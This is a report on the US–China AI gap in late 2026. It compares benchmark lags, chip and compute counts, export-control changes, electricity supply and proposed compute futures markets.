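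Chinese models may also look closer to American ones on the general indexes than on less familiar tests. In September, Epoch published results from a visual reasoning test with questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Few developers had probably prepared for such a test, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

### Models that the public cannot use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. CAISI had access and included the model in the GLM-5.2 report, a rare measurement of how much a restricted model changes the comparison.

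On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best public American model in the table scored 41%, and the restricted Mythos Preview scored 57%. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the American lead, from 19 points to 36. It makes little difference on PortBench, where Mythos Preview scored 80% and the public GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Mythos Preview scored slightly lower than GLM-5.2 on one of the mathematics competitions, but both scores were in the high nineties, so the difference is probably due to chance.

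Public tests therefore understated the American lead in the spring of 2026, by a lot in hacking and by a little elsewhere. Anthropic put Fable 5, which belongs to the same class as the restricted model, on general sale in June, so the restriction kept about two months of progress out of most public comparisons. Later in the year American companies again had stronger models than they were selling, and only the companies know how much stronger. Chinese companies may also hold back models, and CAISI has no access to those.

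### The gap in August and December 2026

On 19 August the newest strong Chinese models were Kimi K3, released five weeks earlier, and GLM-5.3, released five days earlier. The smallest lag behind American models on the general indexes was a little over two months. In June CAISI had put GLM-5.2 six months behind. Kimi K3 was a better model, so the lag on CAISI's tests was probably somewhat under six months by August, but CAISI published no overall score for Kimi K3 to confirm this. In cybersecurity the lag was about six months. The evidence on general ability points to a lag of two to six months, which contradicts claims of parity and claims of an American lead measured in years.

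By Raschka's calculation, Chinese models were about three months behind American ones in December. For cybersecurity, the latest figure was still Epoch's from October, which was six to seven months. The gap had changed little since August. American companies released new models in the autumn, and Moonshot responded with one of its own.

To see whether the gap has narrowed since 2025, it is safest to compare each evaluator only with itself, because their methods differ.

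| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: open models behind closed, cybersecurity | 6–10 months (January–September 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) |
| CAISI: China behind the US, overall | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) |
| Epoch AI: open models behind closed, general index | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January–May 2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence: China behind the US, score gap | 10–15% (average over the previous 12 months) | 6% (June 2026) |

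The gap narrowed in three of the four comparisons. It widened by a month in the fourth, Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, but that one stops in May, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. Its figures are also shorter than Epoch's seven-month average for the two countries, partly because they cover different periods and partly because its open models include American ones. On balance, the Chinese lag has probably shrunk by a month or two since 2025. That change is within the error of any single measurement, but it is more believable because separate evaluators found it.

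The gap could grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models would fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The scores published by early December do not yet support this forecast.

### What a few months are worth

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate applies to the gap between the countries, then

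- a lag of three months is a factor of 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8 in task length;
- a lag of seven months is a factor of 2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8.

The best public models in METR's report could do tasks of up to 27 hours. A model three months behind would manage about 15 hours, or nearly two working days, while one seven months behind would manage about seven hours, or less than one working day. A buyer with a two-day job would notice the difference.

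The calculation assumes that the doubling time held steady throughout the lag, that Chinese models follow the same path as American ones, only later, and that a lag measured on one set of tests carries over to METR's. The last assumption is doubtful. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* wrote that METR's last test of a Chinese model, Kimi K2 in November 2025, gave 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about nine months earlier, in February. This is a single old result reported second-hand, but it fits the pattern in CAISI's tests, where Chinese models fell furthest behind on long tasks. If that is still true, the larger factor is more accurate. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so neither factor is much of a guide to other fields, such as legal work or medicine.

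The gap in ability can grow while the lag in months shrinks. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year once companies had begun to release models that reason at length, compared with six points a year for models that do not. At the slower rate, a seven-month lag means a gap of 3.5 points, while at the faster rate a five-month lag means a gap of nearly six.

A sudden advance has a similar effect. Epoch AI found that open models in early 2026 were four months behind closed ones but scored eight points lower, a difference that would take about seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The closed models had evidently jumped within those four months. Such a jump widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag stays at four months at first and grows only as time passes without the trailing models matching the new score.

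## Counts of chips, data centres and electricity

The American lead is far larger in hardware than in test scores. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Nvidia is on course to ship about 25 times as much compute in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. China is ahead in electricity, but electricity is of little use for AI without chips.

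### How much compute each country has

Analysts add up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A chip that does three times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as three H100e.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the latest estimate of national shares (October 2026), puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures compute by the gigawatts of power it draws, and takes a Chinese share of about 11% from Epoch's data on chip owners. These estimates give the United States about five to seven times as much compute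 as China, which supports Trump's "by a lot" if he meant compute.

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so these figures come from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes one method, which starts from sales and draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press coverage. For example, if a chipmaker reports $40 billion of AI chip sales and its chips cost about $40,000 each, it sold about a million of them. A 20% error in the assumed price causes a similar error in the count.

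Customs records then show which country the chips went to, and company filings show who bought them. Epoch AI calculated from ownership data that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure is close to the share located in the US only by chance, because these companies also run data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also points out that most leading AI developers rent the chips they train on, so a chip's owner is often not its user.

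Analysts can check individual sites with satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to track a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Epoch looks for signs that a building is operating, such as spinning cooling-tower fans, water vapour above the towers and cars parked in front. It estimates the building's power from its cooling equipment, and its compute from the power and the chips Huawei had available. The first building was running by June 2025 and the third by August 2026, bringing the campus to an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents of compute and 170 megawatts of power.

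That is 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore have roughly 1.2 million H100e, more than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

### How wrong the Chinese figures could be

Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because researchers can verify only some of the systems and China publishes little about the rest. Smuggled chips are the largest known gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. One sign of this smuggling in trade data is that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

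These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much smuggling could change the national shares. If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about 2 million H100e, of which 1.3 million did not come from smugglers. Replacing the median with the two ends of Epoch's range gives

1.3 million + 0.29 million ≈ 1.6 million H100e at the low end, and

1.3 million + 1.6 million = 2.9 million H100e at the high end.

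The 2026 AI Index, from Stanford University's AI institute, put the world total at 17.1 million H100e. If that figure is for about the same date, China's share was between 9% and 17%. Even if it was 17%, the United States had about four times as much as China.

China's own count is lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured on 16-bit numbers, and a forecast of 1,037 by the end of that year. An H100 delivers about 0.001 exaflops on such numbers, so the forecast equals about 1.05 million H100e. That is reasonably close to the 1.3 million above, especially since an official count is unlikely to include smuggled chips.

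Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is harder to estimate. Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate because renting it was generally legal. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, reported that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. At $40,000 a chip, that is about 115,000 chips, or under 1% of the world total for chips like the H100. Chinese firms also rent from bigger cloud companies, so the total they rent abroad could be higher.

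Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with Jake Sullivan's estimate of around 40% for China's effective share. If he meant 40% of Nvidia's yearly output, China would need about 9 million H100e a year, several times the total it seems to have had at the end of 2025. His figure of 4% for China's own production is sound as a share of compute but not of chips, because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and each is much slower.

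### The supply chain and China's weak points

Chinese companies are fairly strong at the first step, design. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon all design AI chips. Their main weakness in design is the software that programmers use to run models on the chips. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has had years of improvement from the most demanding AI developers, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is harder to use. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, whenever they could get them.

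The most important chipmaking tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML makes the most advanced ones, and China cannot buy them. Epoch does not expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030.

That limits fabrication, the third step. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, uses older machines and makes up for them by printing the same layer in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for Nvidia's newest chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

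Defects add to the problem. If faults fall at random on a silicon wafer, the share of working chips drops exponentially with the area of each chip:

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*),

where *D* is the number of faults per square millimetre and *A* is the area. Epoch gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these work, *D* is about 0.0026, and only 12% of chips of 800 square millimetres would work. This probably explains why Huawei shrank the pieces of silicon in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimetres in 2025 to about 400 in 2026. At the same fault rate, that change would double the yield from about 18% to 35%. The price is less computing power per chip.

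China's most severe shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them very fast. Without it, a processor sits idle much of the time. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron supply HBM to Nvidia. China's largest producer, CXMT, only began to make it in quantity in 2026. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect, but Epoch expects that stock to run out this year.

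In the last step, assembly, a factory joins processors and memory into one package. China has decades of experience with assembly, and export controls do not cover many of the machines it requires. Huawei therefore plans to work around SMIC's manufacturing limits by stacking processors vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's, which will use a better manufacturing process.

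American strength in this chain comes partly from allies. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the "G7+" group of countries, not the United States alone, as dominant in chips and cloud computing, and China as dominant in critical raw materials. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so a war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

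### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Epoch AI published its comparison of the two companies in September 2026. The prices are approximate, and Huawei's is an assumption.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip for comparison | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak operations per second (4-bit) | 2 × 10^15 | 13.5 × 10^15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Price | about $20,000 | about $40,000 |
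| AI chips produced in 2026, all types | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute produced in 2026 | 0.88 million H100e | 23 million H100e |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as fast, so the chips it makes have about 25 times as much computing power in total. Even at the extremes of Epoch's error ranges, Huawei's total would be no more than 6% of Nvidia's.

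Huawei's new chip does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older. It looks to compare better on value for some work. When a model writes an answer one word at a time, its speed usually depends on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the two companies' chips may be equal on that measure per dollar. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts in H100e, warns that operations per second don't fully measure a chip's usefulness. Huawei also links more chips together than Nvidia does, with 384 in a system it already ships and 8,192 in one due at the end of 2026. Such systems can make up for some of each chip's weakness, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how much.

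Epoch thinks about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that China can make. The other half a million or so need foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia might produce in 2028.

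The comparison leaves out other companies on both sides. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China makes, so the Chinese total would be about 1.1 million H100e. On the US side, Broadcom supplies Google's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will produce all year.

### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

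In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had also required a licence to sell China the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed to fit earlier limits, but it let sales resume that summer.

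A bigger relaxation followed on 15 January 2026, when the government stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. Officials would now decide case by case, if the exporter met conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. Exports of a product to China could not exceed half the number that American customers had bought. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not make American buyers wait longer, an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

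The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that the rule could allow up to a million chips to be exported, and that these would have four times the computing power of the chips China could make for itself in 2026. That ratio is probably too high. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same peak speed, so a million H200s would only slightly exceed the 0.88 million H100 equivalents that Epoch now expects from Huawei. Some of the difference may be because Epoch counts Huawei chips that use foreign memory.

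Chinese buyers bought few H200s, although it was still the best chip they could get under licence. On 20 November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" while China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, but gave no sales figures. Other Chinese buyers were paying smugglers and renting Nvidia chips abroad, so the lack of orders probably had more to do with government policy and the licence conditions than with low demand.

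On 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, which investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Members of Congress used the affair to push for three stricter export bills, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective 19 November, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to rent chips that they could not import.

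The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100,

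1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

so the threshold is only about 760 chips. Operators cannot easily avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule adds up data centres that work together as one.

Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule therefore cannot have affected any model on sale by early December. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

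Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The week before, Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. So the administration relaxed the controls in January and was tightening them by November, but had not decided how much tension with Beijing it would accept.

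### Do the controls preserve the lead?

The case that export controls are holding China back rests mainly on Huawei's production figures. Controls on lithography machines keep SMIC's chips slow, and controls on memory limit their number. Epoch attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to these two restrictions. In 2025 Huawei's best AI chip contained silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had obtained through a shell company or bought before the rules changed. It probably would not have done so if it could have made equivalents in China. Justin Lin's pessimism about overtaking the Americans was also based on a shortage of compute.

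The Council on Foreign Relations argued that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That fits Epoch's estimate that Huawei could make about a million H100e a year by 2028 with Chinese memory. The council overstated the gap when it added that Huawei would make less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. A hundred times Epoch's 2026 figure for Huawei is 88 million H100e, nearly four times what Nvidia will make this year.

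Opponents of the controls say the restrictions force Chinese companies to build what they would otherwise have bought. If DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot get enough Nvidia chips, they must use Huawei's, and as they do, they find faults and help Huawei fix them. Nvidia's software became good in much the same way. Epoch takes this possibility seriously but thinks the process has barely begun.

There is some evidence that China is becoming able to supply its own AI chips. CXMT was using about 5,000 silicon wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 a month by 2028. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips were already running popular models for users and starting to be used to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, though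 Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether this is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese hardware can already train a very large model, which DeepSeek did not manage with R2. The small number of orders for Nvidia's H200s is further evidence if Beijing turned the chips down to protect Huawei's market.

But China was spending heavily on its own chip industry well before the first broad controls in 2022, so not all of this growth is a response to them. The growth also starts from a very small base. The two arguments are compatible, since the controls can deprive China of compute now and, on Epoch's forecasts, give it a stronger chip industry after 2030. Someone who expects the next four years of AI to be decisive should therefore favour the controls, but the risk of creating a rival to Nvidia matters more if the contest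 lasts decades.

### Electricity

Goujon and colleagues rate China as the leader in energy. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new supply much faster. In 2024 it added over 350 gigawatts of wind and solar power, while American companies added about 50 gigawatts of large power plants of all kinds. Wind and solar plants run only part of the time, so these figures overstate the gap in usable power, though the gap is still wide.

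How much does AI need? A current Nvidia chip draws perhaps two to three kilowatts with its share of the server and network, so the 5.9 million chips of 2026 would need

5.9 million × 2 to 3 kilowatts ≈ 12 to 18 gigawatts.

Most of them will go to the United States, where that is a large share of the capacity added in a typical year. American companies can therefore have chips they don't have the power to run. China is short of chips instead. Its 1.5 million Huawei chips need only a few gigawatts, which its grid can easily supply.

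Cheap, plentiful power lets China use less efficient chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, roughly three times as much as new Nvidia hardware. But no amount of electricity would close a 25-to-1 gap in chips.

In August, Trump spoke of power plants being approved in two or three weeks, but he did not say which approvals he meant. A single federal approval might take that long, but no one office approves a whole power plant. A gas plant usually needs an air permit from a state or local agency, local planning consent and a gas supply, and makers of large turbines already have years of orders to fill. Elon Musk's xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre and received it that July.

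Washington had not made the process fast by the end of the year either. *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reported on 30 November that developers faced rules more fragmented than ever. Connecting data centres to the grid is a separate difficulty. According to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told regional grid operators in June to fix their rules for very large customers, and one commissioner said the agency would dictate solutions if they failed.

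Trump also claimed that the companies would feed surplus electricity into the public grid, which is possible but unproven as a general rule. A data centre runs day and night, so its power plant has a surplus only if the owner builds it larger than necessary or has spare generators standing by. The owner also needs a grid connection to sell that surplus, and getting one can take years. Lawmakers were more worried that data centres would pass their grid costs on to other customers. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) describes how both Congress and the White House were working in July on ways to prevent this.

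### Why seven times the compute gives a lead of only months

According to Epoch, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate it takes

9 × log₂(7.2) ≈ 26 months

to grow by a factor of 7.2, the ratio of the American share to the Chinese one. If models depended on national compute alone, Chinese models might be expected to trail by about two years. On the tests they trail by two to seven months.

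One reason is that returns to compute diminish. In early, influential measurements, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so seven times the compute cuts the error by only about 9%. A small drop in error can still make a big difference to what a model can do, but seven times the compute is unlikely to make a model seven times as good.

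National totals are also a poor guide to any one model. Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the leading developers, for advertising systems, smaller models and other companies' services. The frontier depends on how much compute a single developer can put into its best model. If an American developer used 5% of its country's compute for that and a Chinese one used 15%, the American advantage would shrink from 7 times to 2.3 times, equivalent to 11 months instead of 26.

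Better methods can replace a good deal of hardware. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which used more carefully selected training data and similar techniques to match xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A developer that is behind can copy such methods once they are public and avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. It may also distil the leader's model.

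Extra compute may bring benefits that a test of the best model does not measure. A country with more chips can serve more users, run more copies of a model at once and try more research ideas. These advantages bring in money for more chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch.

The coming year should show how much compute matters. Nvidia's 2026 output, 23 million H100e, is larger than the world total that Stanford HAI reported in its 2026 index, and most of those chips have not yet been used to train a model on sale. Over the same period, Huawei will use up its foreign memory, and Chinese companies may lose much of the compute they rent abroad. Chinese models should therefore fall further behind during 2027 if chips matter as much as supporters of the controls believe. If the lag is still about three months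 at the end of that year, the American lead in compute will have mattered much less than its size suggests.

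## Computing power as "digital oil"

The United States has several times as much compute as China, and some American officials and financiers want to trade it like a commodity. The phrase "digital oil" comes from that effort. At the White House meeting on 19 August, CFTC chairman Michael Selig said of computing capacity that "some call it digital oil" and that America "needs to dominate these markets to win the AI race", IANS reported.

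Terry Duffy, the head of the futures exchange company CME Group, has also called compute "the new oil of the 21st century", according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. When Selig said "these markets", he almost certainly meant financial markets in the price of compute, not the markets for chips or electricity. His agency had asked the public that day for advice on compute derivatives, and he said in its press release that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute" (Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026)). Selig was therefore saying what American finance should do, not judging how far ahead American AI already is, as Trump was.

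The CFTC regulates commodity futures, so when its chairman calls compute a commodity, he is also saying that his agency should oversee trading in it. White House policy supported him. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended improving the financial market for compute to give start-ups and academics access to it.

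### How a future on compute would work

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a set amount of something on a later date at a price fixed now. It is made on an exchange, which standardises everything except the price. Some contracts end in physical delivery, so a buyer of oil futures can receive oil. Others end in a cash payment equal to the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the final date. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first, because computing time is awkward to deliver.

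A cash contract needs an official market price, which for compute would be an index of rental prices. An H100 index, for instance, gives the dollar cost of renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips for an hour. CME plans two contracts, one on the H100 and one on the newer B200, using indices from a start-up called Silicon Data. Each would cover the cost of one month's rental, and traders could fix prices up to three years ahead.

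Suppose an AI company will need 1,000 chips for 30 days next year. That is

1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 chip-hours.

The company buys futures at $2.50 an hour, and by the time it needs the chips the market price has risen to $3.25. (These prices are illustrative.) It pays its cloud provider 720,000 × $3.25 = $2.34 million, and the futures pay it

720,000 × ($3.25 − $2.50) = $540,000.

The company's net cost is $1.8 million, the same as it would have paid at $2.50. If the price had instead fallen to $1.75, the company would have paid the provider $1.26 million and lost $540,000 on the futures, for the same total. The futures fix its cost in advance, so it doesn't save money if the price falls.

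A data centre owner can do the reverse, selling futures to fix its income. A bank that has lent money against chips can also sell futures if it fears the chips will lose value.

Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* pointed out that a hedge can fall short if the index does not follow the price of the capacity a customer actually uses. If the index rises to $3.25 but the company's own provider charges $3.60, the company receives only $540,000 and ends up paying $2.85 an hour after the payout. The contract also pays out in cash, so in a severe shortage the company could collect its $540,000 and still have no chips to train its model on.

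### Who had proposed contracts by late 2026

CME and Silicon Data announced their plans in May 2026. In the same month Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced its own compute futures with another start-up, Ornn. CME was the first to set a launch date, 5 October, but missed it. On 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, saying the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기* (정, 2026) reported that week that ICE had still not given a date.

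On 4 November CME agreed to a second delay of 60 days at the CFTC's request, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is unlikely to begin before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026).

It is less clear what Kalshi, a prediction market, offers. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports Duffy's complaint in August that CME faced a long review although Kalshi already offered a similar product. In November, 金融界 listed Kalshi among the companies that had only announced plans. The two reports may refer to different products, since prediction market contracts, unlike futures, usually pay a fixed sum if some event happens.

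The committee whose launch had brought everyone to the White House discussed the subject the next day. The CFTC's meeting notice, *Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026), lists AI as a topic without mentioning compute, but the main proposal in the AI session concerned compute. According to FIA's *From perpetuals to compute futures* (2026), members said that AI developers and data centre operators increasingly wanted hedges, but several doubted that the rental market was standardised, liquid or transparent enough to support them. Some wanted exemptions so that exchanges could test new products, while Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, thought the existing rules were sufficient.

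### Why the regulator hesitated

American law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This is difficult to show for compute. Companies negotiate most rentals privately and do not publish the price, so an index has to rely on the small visible part of the market. Some indices also use cloud providers' advertised rates, which the providers can change whenever they like.

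Suppose an index is based on 100,000 chip-hours of trades in a month, and a trader holds futures on 10 million chip-hours. If he makes all the trades behind the index himself and overpays by 10 cents an hour, he spends an extra $10,000, but the index rises by 10 cents and his futures gain $1 million. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that indices built on short-term rentals would very probably face this kind of manipulation, because the market is thin and its prices can be moved cheaply. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thinks the futures would be useful in principle, but that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand.

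As defences, exchanges can cap the size of any one trader's position, and index firms can discard suspicious trades. But a cap has to be set in proportion to supply, and the CFTC had to ask the public how to estimate the supply of compute. It received more than 100 responses to its questions, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

Even the size of the market is uncertain. The CFTC quotes an academic estimate that the world's AI chips provided services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year at the end of 2025. That is roughly a sixth to a half of the value of the world's oil, which would be about $2.6 trillion a year at 100 million barrels a day and $70 a barrel. Oil's value can be estimated much more precisely because its price is public.

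### How far compute resembles oil

Computing power is like oil in that many businesses cannot work without it, and new supply takes years and a lot of money to build. The physical differences matter more for a futures market than these similarities.

Traders can store oil, which limits how far its future price can rise above today's. If oil costs $70 today and a year's storage and interest come to $6, the price for delivery in a year cannot stay far above $76, because traders would buy oil now, store it and sell it forward until the gap closed. They can't do this with chip-hours, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. The only link between today's price and next year's is therefore people's guesses about demand, new chips and power supply. Keeping a chip in a warehouse is more like leaving an oil well shut than storing oil, and the chip loses value in the meantime.

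Futures on compute are still possible. The CFTC notes that electricity is also hard to store in bulk, and electricity futures have traded for decades. But compute prices can jump because no one holds a stockpile to release in a shortage. That makes hedging more valuable to buyers of compute and riskier for whoever sells the hedge.

Chips also differ from one another and age quickly. Oil comes in grades too, but a barrel of a given grade will be as useful in 2030 as it is now. The H100 dates from 2022, so a three-year contract bought in early 2027 would settle on a design more than seven years old, when an AI developer would probably want something newer. Exchanges can list a new contract for each generation of chip, but this would divide trading among many small markets. Contracts on the price of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, would avoid this. The Hyperliquid Policy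 Center proposed them alongside chip rentals on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). However, tokens from different models are not worth the same, so token contracts would also have to account for differences in quality.

The supply of computing power is more concentrated than the supply of oil. The three largest oil-producing countries, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia, pumped about 40% of the world's oil in 2023, and each has many sellers or competes with many others. One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A single cloud provider could plausibly move an index of compute rental prices, while few oil companies could move the price of crude.

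Governments can restrict the supply of both oil and computing power. When Arab producers embargoed the United States in 1973, the oil on the world market was largely interchangeable, and the price rose for everyone. American chip controls, by contrast, can keep Chinese companies short of chips without raising the price of compute for Americans, and might even lower it. A rental index would then measure the price only for permitted customers. Selig's comparison is strongest on this point, because compute is a strategic good that one country can deny to another, and weakest as a description of how the market would work. The CFTC asked how the risks to small investors of trading a "geopolitically sensitive commodity" would compare with those of trading oil.

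### Whether a market would affect the lead over China

Wilson told the committee's meeting that the United States is racing China and that tools for managing risk are "essential to reducing the cost of capital", which would give American companies an advantage (Lothian (2026), in *CFTC’s New AI Playbook*). The reasoning is sound. Companies borrow heavily to build data centres and repay the loans from rent. A lender that fears a collapse in rents charges more interest or refuses to lend. If the borrower can fix the rent it receives for three years, a good part of a chip's useful life, the loan becomes much safer. Smaller cloud companies could then build more, and start-ups could rent from them without their survival depending on next year's prices.

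Wilson has money at stake, since DRW backs one of the index companies and plans to trade the contracts. Even taking him at his word, the gain looks small. Suppose hedging cut the interest on a $40,000 chip by two percentage points. The saving would be

0.02 × $40,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $0.09 an hour,

or less than 4% of a $2.50 rent. If American companies spent all of it on more chips, they would have perhaps 4% more compute, when they already have about seven times as much as China. A larger cut in interest would help more, and some projects that get no loan at all today might go ahead. But many American data centres are short of electricity, which cheaper credit does not quickly provide. The companies that own most of the compute can already borrow cheaply, and large AI developers often fix their prices through long private contracts, which do much the same job as a future.

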